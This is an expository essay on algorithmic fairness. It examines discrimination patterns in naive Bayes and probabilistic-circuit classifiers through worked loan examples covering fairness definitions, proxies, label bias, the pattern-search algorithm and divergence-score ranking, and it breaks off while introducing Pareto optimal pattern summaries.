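# Domain experts in algorithmic fairness: using reports of discrimination patterns to decide what to remove

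## The claim that experts, not algorithms, solve fairness problems

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how computer models that help make decisions about people (who gets a loan, a job or parole) can disadvantage some of them because of their sex, race or other characteristics, and what to do about it. Much of the technical work defines fairness mathematically and develops procedures that adjust a model until it satisfies one of the definitions. Some researchers have built more modest tools that list the situations in which a model's decision changes once a person's sex or race is known. A domain expert then decides which of those changes are wrong and should be removed.

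In *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*, Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019) present an algorithm that finds discrimination patterns and can remove them from a model. In their last paragraph, they write that real-world fairness problems "are only solved by domain experts", meaning people who understand the process that generated the data, the biases in it, and which modelling assumptions are appropriate. They call their algorithm "only a tool to assist such experts". It lists the patterns, and the expert "can then decide which patterns need to be eliminated".

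The passage conflates claims about knowledge, the tool and authority, which a loan example helps to separate. Suppose a bank wants a model to help it decide on personal loans. It has several thousand files on past loans, each recording the borrower's income, working hours, postcode and sex, and whether the borrower repaid. The bank could use a classifier, a program that learns from such files to sort new applicants into "approve" and "refuse". Each recorded fact that the classifier uses is a feature. Sex is a sensitive attribute here, meaning a personal characteristic that should not improperly affect the decision and that the law often protects.

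**What the expert must know.** The bank's domain expert knows lending and how this bank keeps its records, but need not be able to write the classifier. They would know, for instance, that the bank has repayment records only for people it accepted, so it cannot tell whether the people it refused would have repaid. They might also know that one branch recorded a default after thirty days without payment while another waited ninety. The expert must also know the modelling assumptions. Choi and colleagues use a naive Bayes classifier, a probabilistic model that treats all features as independent of each other once the decision is given. That is a strong assumption in lending, since income and working hours are plainly related. Choi and colleagues warn that their guarantee of fairness between groups holds only if the assumption does, and does not carry over to an arbitrary population.

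The tool computes discrimination patterns, which are sets of known facts about a person in which disclosing a sensitive attribute changes the probability of a favourable decision by more than a chosen threshold. For example, the bank's report might show that, for applicants in part-time work, disclosing that the applicant is a woman lowers the probability of approval from 50 to 38 per cent. The calculation doesn't determine whether that difference is unfair. People also have to set the threshold and choose the sensitive attributes before the tool runs.

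**Who decides.** The passage leaves the decision to the expert, but this part of the claim does not follow from the other two. A bank could ask its credit officers what an entry means and still leave the decision to its lawyers or to a regulator. Choi's later doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic Reasoning for Fair and Robust Decision Making* (2022), gives this question more attention. It reprints most of the paper's conclusion but drops the paragraph on experts. In a separate note on policy making in the same chapter, Choi urges close attention to "who is granted authority and discretion over the tools".

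The 2019 experiments involve no expert. The algorithm removes patterns above the threshold until none remain, so nobody makes the choices that the last paragraph describes.

### An older idea

The idea that software should find candidates and people should judge them is older than the passage. Around 2010, data-mining researchers at Pisa and their collaborators were looking for discrimination in records of past human decisions rather than in a model's behaviour. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *DCUBE*, demonstrated a database of automatically extracted rules that conference visitors could search with their own queries. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) describes this line of work as an aid to the "anti-discrimination analyst", who otherwise faces a huge space of possibly discriminatory situations. It also criticises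 the output because a large set of rules covers many local, overlapping niches without giving an overall account of who suffers discrimination.

Ruggieri and Turini then turned the practice into a procedure in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* (KDD stands for "knowledge discovery in databases"). They based it on *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation* (Romei, Ruggieri and Turini, 2013), which used real records to look for gender discrimination in the assessment of research proposals. They call discrimination discovery an "iterative and interactive process" because the user may need to go back and try other algorithms, parameters or measures, and because several stages need a domain expert to make a decision or analyse the previous step's results. Their expert is therefore involved from an early stage, whereas the expert in the later passage receives a finished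 list. They also expect the analyst to validate findings legally as well as statistically.

A sequel to the 2019 paper repeats the claim in a slightly different form. *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi, 2022) extends the search for patterns to probabilistic circuits, a more flexible family of models built from sums and products. The paper concludes that interpreting any pattern in the context of the application "remains the responsibility of domain experts and developers". Unlike the earlier claim, this sentence omits "only", includes developers, and mentions interpreting patterns but not choosing what to eliminate.

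### What "fair" can mean for a loan

Researchers use several definitions of fairness, and the same classifier can be fair by one and unfair by another. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank for loans, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A classifier approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, for men and women alike. It therefore approves 56 men (48 who would repay and 8 who would not) and 44 women (32 and 12).

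Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups. The bank's classifier has approval rates that differ by twelve points, so it fails. It does exactly satisfy equalized odds, which requires the groups to have equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought parity was seriously flawed. A bank could satisfy parity by choosing carefully among the men and almost at random among the women, as long as the percentages matched, and they note that this can happen by accident when there is little data on one group. A classifier that predicted repayment perfectly, approving exactly the 60 men and 40 women who would repay, would also fail parity.

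Individual fairness compares people instead of groups and holds that similar applicants should receive similar decisions. Someone has to decide what counts as similar, such as whether a part-time and a full-time worker who earn the same each year are alike for the purpose of a loan. Hardt and colleagues remark that a suitable measure of similarity can be hard to find in practice.

All the figures in this example come from the bank's records, which may be wrong. If women more often held their loans at the branch that recorded a default after thirty days, some of the 60 women marked as bad risks would have counted as good ones at the other branch. This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups and that a model then learns. Equalized odds does not protect against it, because the calculation treats the recorded outcome as true. Choi gives the example of models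 that predict reoffending, which generally learn from records of re-arrest. Re-arrest is not the same as reoffending, and the records may be biased.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) deliberately corrupts training data to test how much damage label bias can do. The researchers took seven datasets, including one on German credit risk, and changed a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. In other runs they removed members of that group from the training data, or strengthened or weakened the features that reveal group membership. They left the test data unchanged. Removing people did less harm than the researchers had expected from the literature, while label bias combined with revealing features could do far more. Because they introduced the bias themselves, the experiment shows how such errors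 can affect a model, but not how common they are in a bank's files.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Researchers have long distrusted fairness through unawareness, which means removing an attribute such as sex from the data so that the classifier cannot use it. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, found that removing all the discriminatory attributes is not enough when other background knowledge is available. They connected the problem with redlining, the practice of refusing service to certain neighbourhoods and so to the racial groups that live there.

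The problem comes from proxies, variables that carry information about a sensitive attribute, as a postcode may about race. If most of the bank's part-time applicants are women, a classifier without access to sex can still score part-time workers lower, and most of the people it rejects for working part-time will be women. Variables can also act as proxies in combination. Ceccon and colleagues mention first names in a CV, which reveal gender on their own, and browsing histories, which reveal it in combination. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also concludes that leaving demographics out reduces explicit bias but does not rule out implicit bias.

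Some proxies are also hard to spot. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) of the lending company Upstart considers a yes-or-no variable that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. A field for maternity pay on a loan form would come close. Its overall correlation with sex may be weak because most women leave it blank, but almost everyone who fills it in is a woman. A sufficiently complex model can use the field to single out these women.

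*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. In its synthetic loan data, simply removing the protected attributes worked better than explicit fairness interventions. The study includes the caveat that its artificial applicants may have had weaker proxies than real ones do. I therefore read the result more as a sign that outcomes depend on the data than as a vindication of unawareness. Choi similarly notes that a variable may be innocuous in one population and a problematic proxy in another.

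Deletion also makes it harder to produce a pattern report, because a bank with no information on sex cannot work out how disclosing an applicant's sex would change a decision. Lenders often lack such records and estimate group membership from surnames and addresses. Sharma uses group membership to find the proxies and train a correction for them, but not to make the lending decision.

### Three ways to divide the work

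The simplest approach, in principle, is automatic repair. Someone picks a definition of fairness, and a procedure changes the data, the training or the output until the model meets it. Hardt and colleagues change only the output. For a yes-or-no classifier, their method sets separate probabilities for men and women of approving someone the classifier would approve and of approving someone it would refuse. A standard optimisation finds the four values that equalise the error rates with the least loss of accuracy. A bank using this method might grant loans to a random fraction of the women its classifier had turned down. Nobody has to consider what working hours or postcodes mean. Hardt and colleagues write that going beyond the bare statistics would require "subjective interpretation" or assumptions about particular features, which they want to avoid. Other repairs, as Choi and colleagues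 recount, alter the outcomes recorded for borderline past cases or adjust the other features to weaken their link with the sensitive attribute. Choi and colleagues' own algorithm is also an automatic repair when it runs to the end without an expert.

At the opposite extreme, a person reviews individual cases. A loan officer reads each application and may overrule the classifier's recommendation. Each correction helps only one applicant. The model doesn't change, so the next person with the same facts on file gets the same recommendation.

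The arrangement in the 2019 passage, the subject here, lies between these two. The expert judges situations instead of applicants, either before the model goes into use or during an audit. For the entry on part-time workers, the bank's credit officer might ask whether the gap reflects something about repayment or just how two branches happened to keep their books. If the officer decides to remove the pattern, the developers retrain the model with it excluded. The decision to remove or keep the pattern applies to every later applicant whom the entry describes.

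Lenders already do something similar one feature at a time. Sharma cites earlier research that found institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables", based on both statistics and discussion. Sharma's own test flags a feature when some range of its values predicts group membership more strongly than a threshold the lender sets. Credit scores are one reference point for that threshold. People in the industry have reviewed them and agreed to accept them, although they clearly differ between demographic groups.

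## What a discrimination pattern measures

One entry in the bank's report said that, for applicants in part-time work, disclosing that the applicant is a woman lowers the probability of approval from 50 to 38 per cent. Choi and colleagues define the quantity behind such an entry as

Δ(x, y) = P(d | x, y) − P(d | y).

Here d is the favourable decision, x is the sensitive information that the applicant discloses, and y is whatever else the bank knows. The vertical bar means "given", so P(d | y) is the probability of approval for someone who works part-time, and P(d | x, y) is the probability for a woman who works part-time. The difference is −0.12, and its absolute value, 0.12, is the discrimination score. If the score exceeds a threshold δ, x and y together form a discrimination pattern. The bank's entry is a pattern at δ = 0.1 but not at δ = 0.15. A model with no patterns at threshold δ is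 δ-fair.

The disclosed part, x, may combine several sensitive attributes, and any that it leaves out may appear in y. The report can therefore show how disclosing sex changes the result for an applicant whose race the bank already knows. All the probabilities come from the model, so a pattern describes the bank's real applicants only as far as the model fits them.

### One model, many classifiers

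Most definitions of fairness assume that a classifier has every feature for every person. But real applicants leave boxes blank, and some facts cost money to collect. Choi gives the example of a doctor who makes a diagnosis without running every possible test. A probabilistic model can still make a prediction by averaging over the values that the missing feature might take, weighting each by its probability given the known facts.

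One model therefore acts as a different classifier for each set of features the bank might know. With three features there are eight classifiers, including one for an applicant the bank knows nothing about. With the 20 features that Choi and colleagues use from the German credit data, there are more than a million, and a check on complete application forms covers only one of them.

Choi and colleagues show why this matters with a naive Bayes classifier that has one sensitive feature, X, and two others, Y1 and Y2. They leave the features unnamed. To make the numbers easier to follow, let x mean that the applicant is a man and not-x a woman, y1 that the applicant owns a home, and y2 that they are a long-standing customer. The model has these probabilities:

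- P(d) = 0.2, so it favours 200 of every 1,000 applicants.
- P(x | d) = 0.8 and P(x | not-d) = 0.5.
- P(y1 | d) = 0.7 and P(y1 | not-d) = 0.1.
- P(y2 | d) = 0.8 and P(y2 | not-d) = 0.3.

In the first case, the bank knows only that the applicant is a woman. Women make up 20 per cent of the 200 approved applicants (40 women) and 50 per cent of the 800 refused (400 women), so her probability of approval is 40/440, or 0.091. It was 0.2 before she disclosed her sex, so Δ = −0.109.

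Now suppose the bank knows that the applicant owns a home. There are 140 approved homeowners and 80 refused ones, so the probability of approval is 140/220, or 0.636. Naive Bayes treats sex and home ownership as independent once the decision is given, so women are again 20 per cent of the approved homeowners (28) and 50 per cent of the refused ones (40). If the applicant discloses that she is a woman, her probability of approval falls to 28/68, or 0.412, so Δ is now −0.225.

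If the bank also knows that she is a new customer (not-y2), the counts fall to 28 approved and 56 refused, a probability of 0.333. Among women, the counts are 5.6 and 28, a probability of 0.167, so Δ = −0.167. The same steps give the score for every combination of known facts. The differences in the table are rounded after subtraction.

| Other known facts | Sex unknown | Woman | Man | Δ for a woman | Δ for a man |
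|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.286 | −0.109 | +0.086 |
| Homeowner | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.737 | −0.225 | +0.100 |
| Not a homeowner | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.118 | −0.045 | +0.041 |
| Long-standing customer | 0.400 | 0.211 | 0.516 | −0.189 | +0.116 |
| New customer | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.103 | −0.039 | +0.036 |
| Homeowner, long-standing | 0.824 | 0.651 | 0.882 | −0.172 | +0.058 |
| Homeowner, new | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.444 | −0.167 | +0.111 |
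| Not a homeowner, long-standing | 0.182 | 0.082 | 0.262 | −0.100 | +0.080 |
| Not a homeowner, new | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.037 | −0.014 | +0.013 |

With δ at 0.2, both scores in the first row, which compares women and men as groups, are well under the threshold. The scores in the last four rows, which cover applicants who have disclosed everything, are also under it. (Choi and colleagues give 0.167 as the highest score with full information, but it is 0.172, for a woman who is a homeowner and a long-standing customer. The difference does not affect their point.) The model passes both tests but still has one discrimination pattern, in which a woman who owns a home and has not said how long she has been a customer would have done much better if she had also left her sex blank.

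### Smaller groups have larger scores

The two right-hand columns differ in size, although each row compares the same women with the same men. The reason is that P(d | y) is itself an average over both groups. Let s be the share of women among the people with known facts y. Then

P(d | y) = s · P(d | woman, y) + (1 − s) · P(d | man, y).

Subtracting this from the women's probability gives

Δ(woman, y) = (1 − s) · [P(d | woman, y) − P(d | man, y)].

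When an attribute has two values, a group's discrimination score is the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share. In the first row of the table, the gap is 0.195, and the model's applicants are 56 per cent men and 44 per cent women. The women's score is 0.195 × 0.56 = 0.109, and the men's is 0.195 × 0.44 = 0.086.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose that two groups' approval rates differ by 20 points and the bank sets δ at 0.1. If one group makes up a tenth of applicants, its score is 0.18 and the other group's is 0.02, so the report lists only the small group. If the groups are equal in size, both scores are exactly 0.1, which does not exceed the threshold, so the report lists nothing. Experts comparing entries should therefore use the gap in approval rates, which is the score divided by the other group's share.

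In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) also start from the difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate, but they multiply it by the group's share of the population. With two groups, the result for each is s(1 − s) times the gap. A 20-point gap then counts for 0.05 when the groups are equal in size and for 0.018 when one of them is a tenth of applicants, so the ranking reverses. Kearns and colleagues want an auditor to be able to disregard very small groups because data on a few people give unreliable rates. The discrimination score doesn't give small groups less weight, which keeps small minorities in the report but also lets in noisy estimates. Choi and colleagues deal with this separately, when they rank the patterns.

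Sharma runs into a related problem when testing for proxies. Suppose a lender flags a feature whenever some of its values make membership of a group 95 per cent likely. For a group that makes up half the population, those values must be 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. For a group of 3 per cent they must be about 614 times as common, so the test would hardly ever flag a proxy for a rare group. Sharma therefore fixes that ratio and lets the percentage vary with the group's size.

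### In naive Bayes, the same factor applies everywhere

The women's scores in the table range from 0.014 to 0.225. The model has no special rule for women who own homes, though the scores might suggest that it treats them especially badly.

The odds of approval are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. Disclosing x multiplies these odds by P(x | d, y) / P(x | not-d, y). Naive Bayes assumes that x and y are independent given the decision, so the factor simplifies to P(x | d) / P(x | not-d). For a woman it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, whatever else the bank knows. A female homeowner's odds fall from 1.75 to 0.7, and the odds of a woman with no other known facts fall from 0.25 to 0.1. For a man the factor is always 1.6.

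The scores vary because the same factor moves a probability further in the middle of the scale than near 0 or 1. Choi and colleagues calculate the largest score a given factor can produce, which simplifies to (1 − √k) / (1 + √k) for a factor k below 1. With k = 0.4, the maximum is 0.225 and occurs when the starting probability is 0.613. Homeowners start very close to that, at 0.636. For men the maximum is 0.117, so no set of known facts could make "man" a pattern at δ = 0.2 in this model.

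A credit officer who reads the entry on women homeowners should therefore ask why women are half of the refused applicants and only a fifth of the approved ones, rather than look for something odd in the bank's treatment of homeowners. Every entry about women in this model comes from those two figures.

The choice of scale also affects which applicants seem worst off. At the bottom of the table, disclosing that the applicant is a woman lowers the probability from 0.023 to 0.009. The score is tiny, but her chances fall by 59 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the woman in the flagged pattern. Choi and colleagues mention that the definition can use relative differences instead if, in the application at hand, the seriousness of the unfairness depends on how likely the person was to succeed.

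Arizona State University's *Targeted Removal of Unwanted Biases in Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), a summary of a student project, states that biases have more influence on decisions when other inputs are missing. In the example, this is true when comparing a homeowner with one blank to a homeowner with none, but false when the comparison is with an applicant who has disclosed nothing, whose score is only 0.109. On the odds scale, the influence never changes. But extra facts often push the probability towards 0 or 1, where the score shrinks, which helps explain why a test on complete forms can miss a pattern.

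In naive Bayes the factor is the same in every context, but in a probabilistic circuit it can vary, so a pattern confined to homeowners may reflect something particular about them. Kearns and colleagues describe a classifier that approves only black men and white women, in a population where race and sex are independent and evenly split. It approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. A circuit can represent this classifier, and disclosing that a black applicant is a woman would have a score of 0.5. Naive Bayes cannot represent it, because race and sex would each have a factor of 1, and so would the two together. So if a bank fits naive Bayes to decisions of this kind, the pattern report will be empty.

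### How the score relates to other definitions of fairness

If y is empty, the score compares one group's approval rate with the overall rate, so a low score means the model is close to statistical parity. The gap between two groups is the sum of their scores, so in a δ-fair model it can be as large as 2δ. A model can satisfy parity overall and still have discrimination patterns once other facts are known.

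At the other extreme, x covers all the sensitive attributes and y covers everything else. This resembles individual fairness if "similar" people are those who differ only in sensitive attributes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the definition cannot express subtler kinds of similarity, such as that between a part-time and a full-time worker who earn the same. Here too, δ-fairness limits the difference between two people who differ only in sensitive attributes to 2δ, not to δ as they write. In the table, a man and a woman who are both homeowners and new customers have probabilities of 0.444 and 0.167, a difference of 0.278, although neither pattern's score reaches 0.2.

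Software testers usually measure that difference directly. In an example from *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025), a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The tester changes only the person's age, from 23 to 33, and counts any change in the prediction as a fairness bug. The discrimination score instead compares a disclosed value of the sensitive attribute with a blank, so a bank that never leaves the sex field blank may find the testers' comparison more relevant.

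A model can meet the standard fairness definitions and still have a great many discrimination patterns. Selvam and colleagues showed this with COMPAS, a dataset that researchers use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They trained probabilistic circuits on the original data and on versions whose non-sensitive features they had adjusted with a repair method by Feldman and colleagues. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the strength of the repair. Each gap in the table below is the largest difference between groups in the rates that the definition requires to be equal.

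| Repair strength | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Patterns, δ = 0.05 | Patterns, δ = 0.1 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.183 | 0.752 | 3,866 | 1,761 | 0.372 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 1,320 | 311 | 0.208 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 488 | 11 | 0.112 |
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 659 | 64 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 894 | 74 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 578 | 34 | 0.123 |

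Repair improved every measure, but a model that did better on one could do worse on another. The model with the smallest parity gap, 0.014, had more discrimination patterns than the model with a gap of 0.016. Even at a repair strength of 0.95, disclosing sensitive information changed the probability by more than 22 percentage points for at least one set of known facts.

The zeros in the equalized-odds column are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. Selvam and colleagues also report the ratio between the lowest and highest group probabilities, and at half strength the two figures together imply that every group had a probability of roughly 0.9 or more of a favourable prediction. If the model turns any probability above one half into a "yes", nearly everyone gets the same prediction and the groups' error rates match automatically. The pattern counts can also mislead. Adding a fact to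 one pattern often produces another, so many of the 578 patterns overlap and shouldn't be counted as separate problems. The highest score is better evidence than the count that the standard measures had missed something.

Choi and colleagues had earlier tried the same repair with naive Bayes. The unrepaired COMPAS model had 2,695 patterns at δ = 0.1. Partial repair left between 2,470 and 3,069, increasing the count at one setting. Full repair removed all the patterns from naive Bayes, but the circuit trained on fully repaired data still had 34. Patterns evidently can depend on the type of model as well as on the data.

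### What the score leaves out

The score measures how far a disclosure moves a probability, but it doesn't account for whether the move changes the bank's decision. A bank usually turns the probability into a yes or a no. Suppose it approves anyone above 0.5. In the worked example, a long-standing customer starts at 0.400, and disclosing that he is a man raises this to 0.516. The disclosure gets him the loan, although his score of 0.116 is far below the threshold for a discrimination pattern. A woman with the same record has a higher score, 0.189, but the bank refuses her whether or not she discloses her sex.

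Choi and colleagues distinguish their approach from causal ones, which investigate how the world produced a potentially unfair decision. Suppose that a circuit approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, and that 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women have high incomes. If there are equal numbers of men and women, an applicant who leaves income blank has a 50 per cent chance of approval. Disclosing that she is a woman lowers it to 40 per cent, a score of 0.1, because her sex is evidence about her income. Once she fills in her income, disclosing her sex changes nothing. A direct penalty for being a woman could produce the same score on the incomplete form.

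**Wrong labels.** The model learns d from the bank's records. Suppose that 60 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women repay, but the bank wrongly records a fifth of the women's repayments as defaults. The recorded rate for women is then 60 per cent too. The model learns that sex makes no difference, so the score is zero, even though women have lost the advantage their repayments should have earned them. In *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck add a hidden variable for the unbiased label and treat the recorded label as a distorted version of it. This requires an assumption about the hidden label, and they assume that it satisfies demographic parity. That would be wrong in this example, because women do repay more often.

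**Proxies among the known facts.** Under the group-share formula, if nearly everyone with known facts y is a woman, the men's share is close to zero, and so is the women's score, however large the gap between the sexes. If 99 per cent of the people who fill in the maternity-pay field on a loan form are women, disclosing that such an applicant is a woman can change her probability of approval by at most one percentage point. The model could refuse all of these applicants, and the entry for women who receive maternity pay would still have a score near zero. The damage might show up in the comparison of all women with all applicants, but that comparison would not identify the field responsible.

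Proxies of this kind can be local. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines a proxy relative to a context, which is a condition under which one variable reveals the value of another. Being a student might reveal an applicant's sex at a branch beside a women's college and nowhere else. The women's score would then vanish at that branch only, and an expert could misread the missing entry as a sign of better treatment. The testers' method of changing one value also works poorly here, because changing "woman" to "man" on a form that reports maternity pay produces a description that fits almost nobody. In *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, Cooper and Bousdira (2026) propose calling a decision fair if some minimal set of facts sufficient to justify it contains no protected feature. They find that ignoring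 the constraints between features can completely change whether a decision counts as fair.

Jojic, the student who carried out the Arizona State project under Choi's supervision, says that the discrimination score misses proxies inside y. To address this, before searching for patterns, he uses a neural network to convert the non-sensitive features into new variables that still predict the decision but hide the sensitive attributes. He then trains a probabilistic circuit while penalising high-scoring patterns. He reports that on COMPAS, after this treatment, the non-sensitive information no longer favoured any value of a protected attribute over another. However, the report would be harder for people to interpret, because the known facts in an entry would now be outputs of a neural network. A credit officer who can judge an entry about part-time work would have little to say about those outputs.

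## Finding patterns and cutting them down to a readable report

The lending model in the previous section had only three features, and its table of scores covered all 18 possible patterns. Adding a yes-or-no feature triples the number of patterns, because the bank may know the answer is yes, know it is no, or not know it. If the added feature is sensitive, the number grows more than fivefold, because the applicant may also disclose either answer. Choi and colleagues count about 15,000 possible patterns for COMPAS, which has seven features in their version. They count 11 million for Adult, an income-prediction dataset with thirteen features, and 23 billion for the German credit data, which has twenty.

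In the naive Bayes model of COMPAS, 2,695 patterns exceed the threshold of δ = 0.1, almost a fifth of all possible patterns. An expert who spent two minutes on each would need about ninety hours. A usable tool therefore has to find the patterns without scoring every candidate, and then shorten the list.

### A search that skips most candidates

Choi and colleagues use branch-and-bound search, a standard method for problems with too many combinations to check one by one. The search starts from a blank form and takes one feature at a time. It tries leaving the feature blank, then tries each value as a known fact and, if the feature is sensitive, as a disclosed fact too. After each addition, it computes the discrimination score and lists the pattern if the score exceeds δ. It then computes an upper bound, a number that the score cannot exceed whatever further facts the bank learns. If the bound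 is no higher than δ, the search skips every pattern that adds facts to the current one.

With δ at 0.2, the search of the lending model goes as follows:

1. Disclose "man". The score is 0.086. A man's score cannot exceed 0.117, so the search skips the other eight patterns for men.
2. Disclose "woman". The score is 0.109, but the bound is 0.225, so the search continues.
3. Add "homeowner". The score is 0.225, which makes this a discrimination pattern. The bound is still above 0.2, so the search also checks long-standing customers (0.172) and new ones (0.167).
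4. Try "not a homeowner" instead. The score is 0.045. Someone without a home has at most a 0.182 probability of approval before disclosing her sex, and from there the drop is only 0.100. The search skips both extensions.
5. Leave home ownership blank. The probability before disclosure is now at most 0.400, from which the drop is 0.189, so the search skips the last two patterns.

The search has computed six of the 18 scores and found one pattern. There can be no others, because the search skipped a candidate only when the bound ruled it out. If a search finishes with an empty list, the model is certified δ-fair.

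With a small change, the search returns only the highest-scoring patterns, say the top ten. It keeps the ten best found so far and uses the lowest score among them as the threshold. That threshold rises as the search finds better patterns, so it can skip more and more patterns.

### What makes the bound easy or hard to compute

The bound has to cover every extension without checking each one. In naive Bayes, the score depends only on the fixed factor by which disclosure multiplies the odds and on the probability before disclosure. The search finds the lowest and highest values this probability could take, then uses a formula to calculate the largest change for any value in that range.

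Finding the two extremes is easy because each feature affects the odds separately. To get the highest probability, the search gives each blank feature the value most common among approved applicants relative to refused ones. Twenty blank yes-or-no features can be filled in more than a million ways, but the search makes only twenty choices. It handles any sensitive attributes the applicant has not yet disclosed the same way.

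In a probabilistic circuit, the factor can change with the context, so this formula no longer works. Selvam and colleagues instead find the highest and lowest probabilities of approval, both with the disclosure and without it. Their bound is the larger of two gaps: the highest probability with the disclosure minus the lowest without it, and the highest without it minus the lowest with it. The bound is safe, but it is loose because the extremes may belong to very different people. In the lending model, it would compare a woman who is a new customer and doesn't own a home (0.009) with a long-standing customer who owns one (0.824). The bound for women would be 0.81, compared with 0.225 from the naive Bayes formula.

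Even this bound requires a circuit with the right structure. Selvam and colleagues first show that they need to consider only complete forms, since the probability for a form with blanks is an average over the ways of completing it. They then look for the complete form that is most common among approved people relative to refused ones. Their algorithm can do this efficiently if the circuit meets these conditions:

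- **Decision at the top.** Approved and refused people have separate sub-circuits.
- **Compatibility.** Wherever the two sub-circuits multiply, they divide the features into the same groups. The algorithm can then find the best ratio for each group and multiply the results.
- **Determinism.** For any complete form, at most one input to each sum is above zero. A sum then works like a choice between options, and the algorithm compares every option in one sub-circuit with every option in the other.

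Comparing pairs of options can make the running time grow with the square of the circuit's size. Selvam and colleagues used a learning method that produces suitable circuits, and their circuits were small, with 89 to 291 nodes.

The table shows the share of the space that each search explored to find the single pattern with the highest discrimination score. The circuit figures are shares calculated from the speedups that Selvam and colleagues report.

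| Dataset | Features (sensitive) | Possible patterns | Explored, naive Bayes | Explored, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 (4) | 15,000 | 0.8% | 37% |
| Income | 8 (2) | 11,000 | not tested | 82% |
| Adult | 13 (4) | 11 million | 0.02% | 76% |
| German credit | 20 (4) | 23 billion | 1 in 13 million | not tested |

On the German data, the naive Bayes search checked only about 1,700 of the 23 billion candidates. Circuits lose most of this advantage, probably largely because their bound is looser. The COMPAS search took 24.4 seconds, compared with 40.2 for checking every candidate. The best result for circuits was a 24-fold reduction on Adult, when ranking patterns by divergence score.

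### Which pattern comes first

When an expert has time for only a few entries, ranking them by discrimination score can put a pattern that applies to very few people at the top. In the naive Bayes model of COMPAS, the top-ranked pattern concerns white married women over 30, among people on probation with pretrial status. Disclosing those four sensitive attributes changes the prediction by 0.42, but the model estimates that the whole description fits 0.02 per cent of people, or about ten of the 48,834 in the dataset. Naive Bayes also calculates the score by combining separate figures for race, marriage, sex and so on, rather than by measuring those ten people directly, so it can produce a large score for a combination that hardly appears in the data.

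Choi and colleagues therefore propose the divergence score, which measures how much the model's distribution must change for the pattern to disappear. Let P be the current distribution, and let Q be an altered one that satisfies two conditions. The pattern's discrimination score under Q must be no more than δ, and Q must agree with P about everyone who does not fit the pattern. The divergence score is the smallest possible value of

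KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P / Q),

where the sum runs over every combination of decision and features. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The second condition leaves only one thing to adjust, which is how many of the people who fit the pattern get a favourable decision. The share of all applicants whose decision must change is

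r = (|Δ(x, y)| − δ) / (1/P(x, y) − 1/P(y)).

In the lending model with δ at 0.1, women who own homes have a score of 0.225. Approving another 12 of them per 1,000 applicants would lower that score to the threshold. Women who are long-standing customers have a lower score, 0.189, but there are more than twice as many of them, so the bank would have to approve another 22 per 1,000 applicants. Their divergence score is therefore higher, and ranking by divergence puts them above the women who own homes.

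The table lists all nine patterns in the lending model at this threshold, with divergence scores multiplied by 1,000. The last column is explained below.

| Disclosed | Known facts | Discrimination score | Share of applicants | Divergence score | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Homeowner | 0.225 | 6.8% | 4.47 | Yes |
| Woman | Long-standing customer | 0.189 | 15.2% | 7.52 | Yes |
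| Woman | Homeowner, long-standing | 0.172 | 3.4% | 0.80 | No |
| Woman | Homeowner, new customer | 0.167 | 3.4% | 1.15 | No |
| Man | Long-standing customer | 0.116 | 24.8% | 0.89 | Yes |
| Man | Homeowner, new customer | 0.111 | 5.0% | 0.08 | No |
| Woman | None | 0.109 | 44.0% | 0.64 | Yes |
| Man | Homeowner | 0.100 | 15.2% | under 0.01 | No |
| Woman | Not a homeowner, long-standing | 0.100 | 11.8% | under 0.01 | No |

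On COMPAS, the top entry in the divergence ranking is married people over 30, with nothing else known about them. Their discrimination score is 0.19, and they make up 3.33 per cent of the population. An expert would probably learn more from this entry than from the one about ten people.

The divergence ranking also depends on the threshold δ, because it counts only the part of each score above δ. The entry for women with no known facts covers 44 per cent of applicants, but it comes sixth because its score barely exceeds the threshold of 0.1. If the bank set δ at 0.05, it would come first.

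### Minimal, maximal and Pareto optimal patterns

A ranked list can fill up with variations on one problem. In the table above, the four highest-scoring entries all concern women, and three of them concern homeowners. Selvam and colleagues propose summaries that use a few patterns to represent many. They define these summaries using extensions, which are patterns made by adding facts to an existing pattern.

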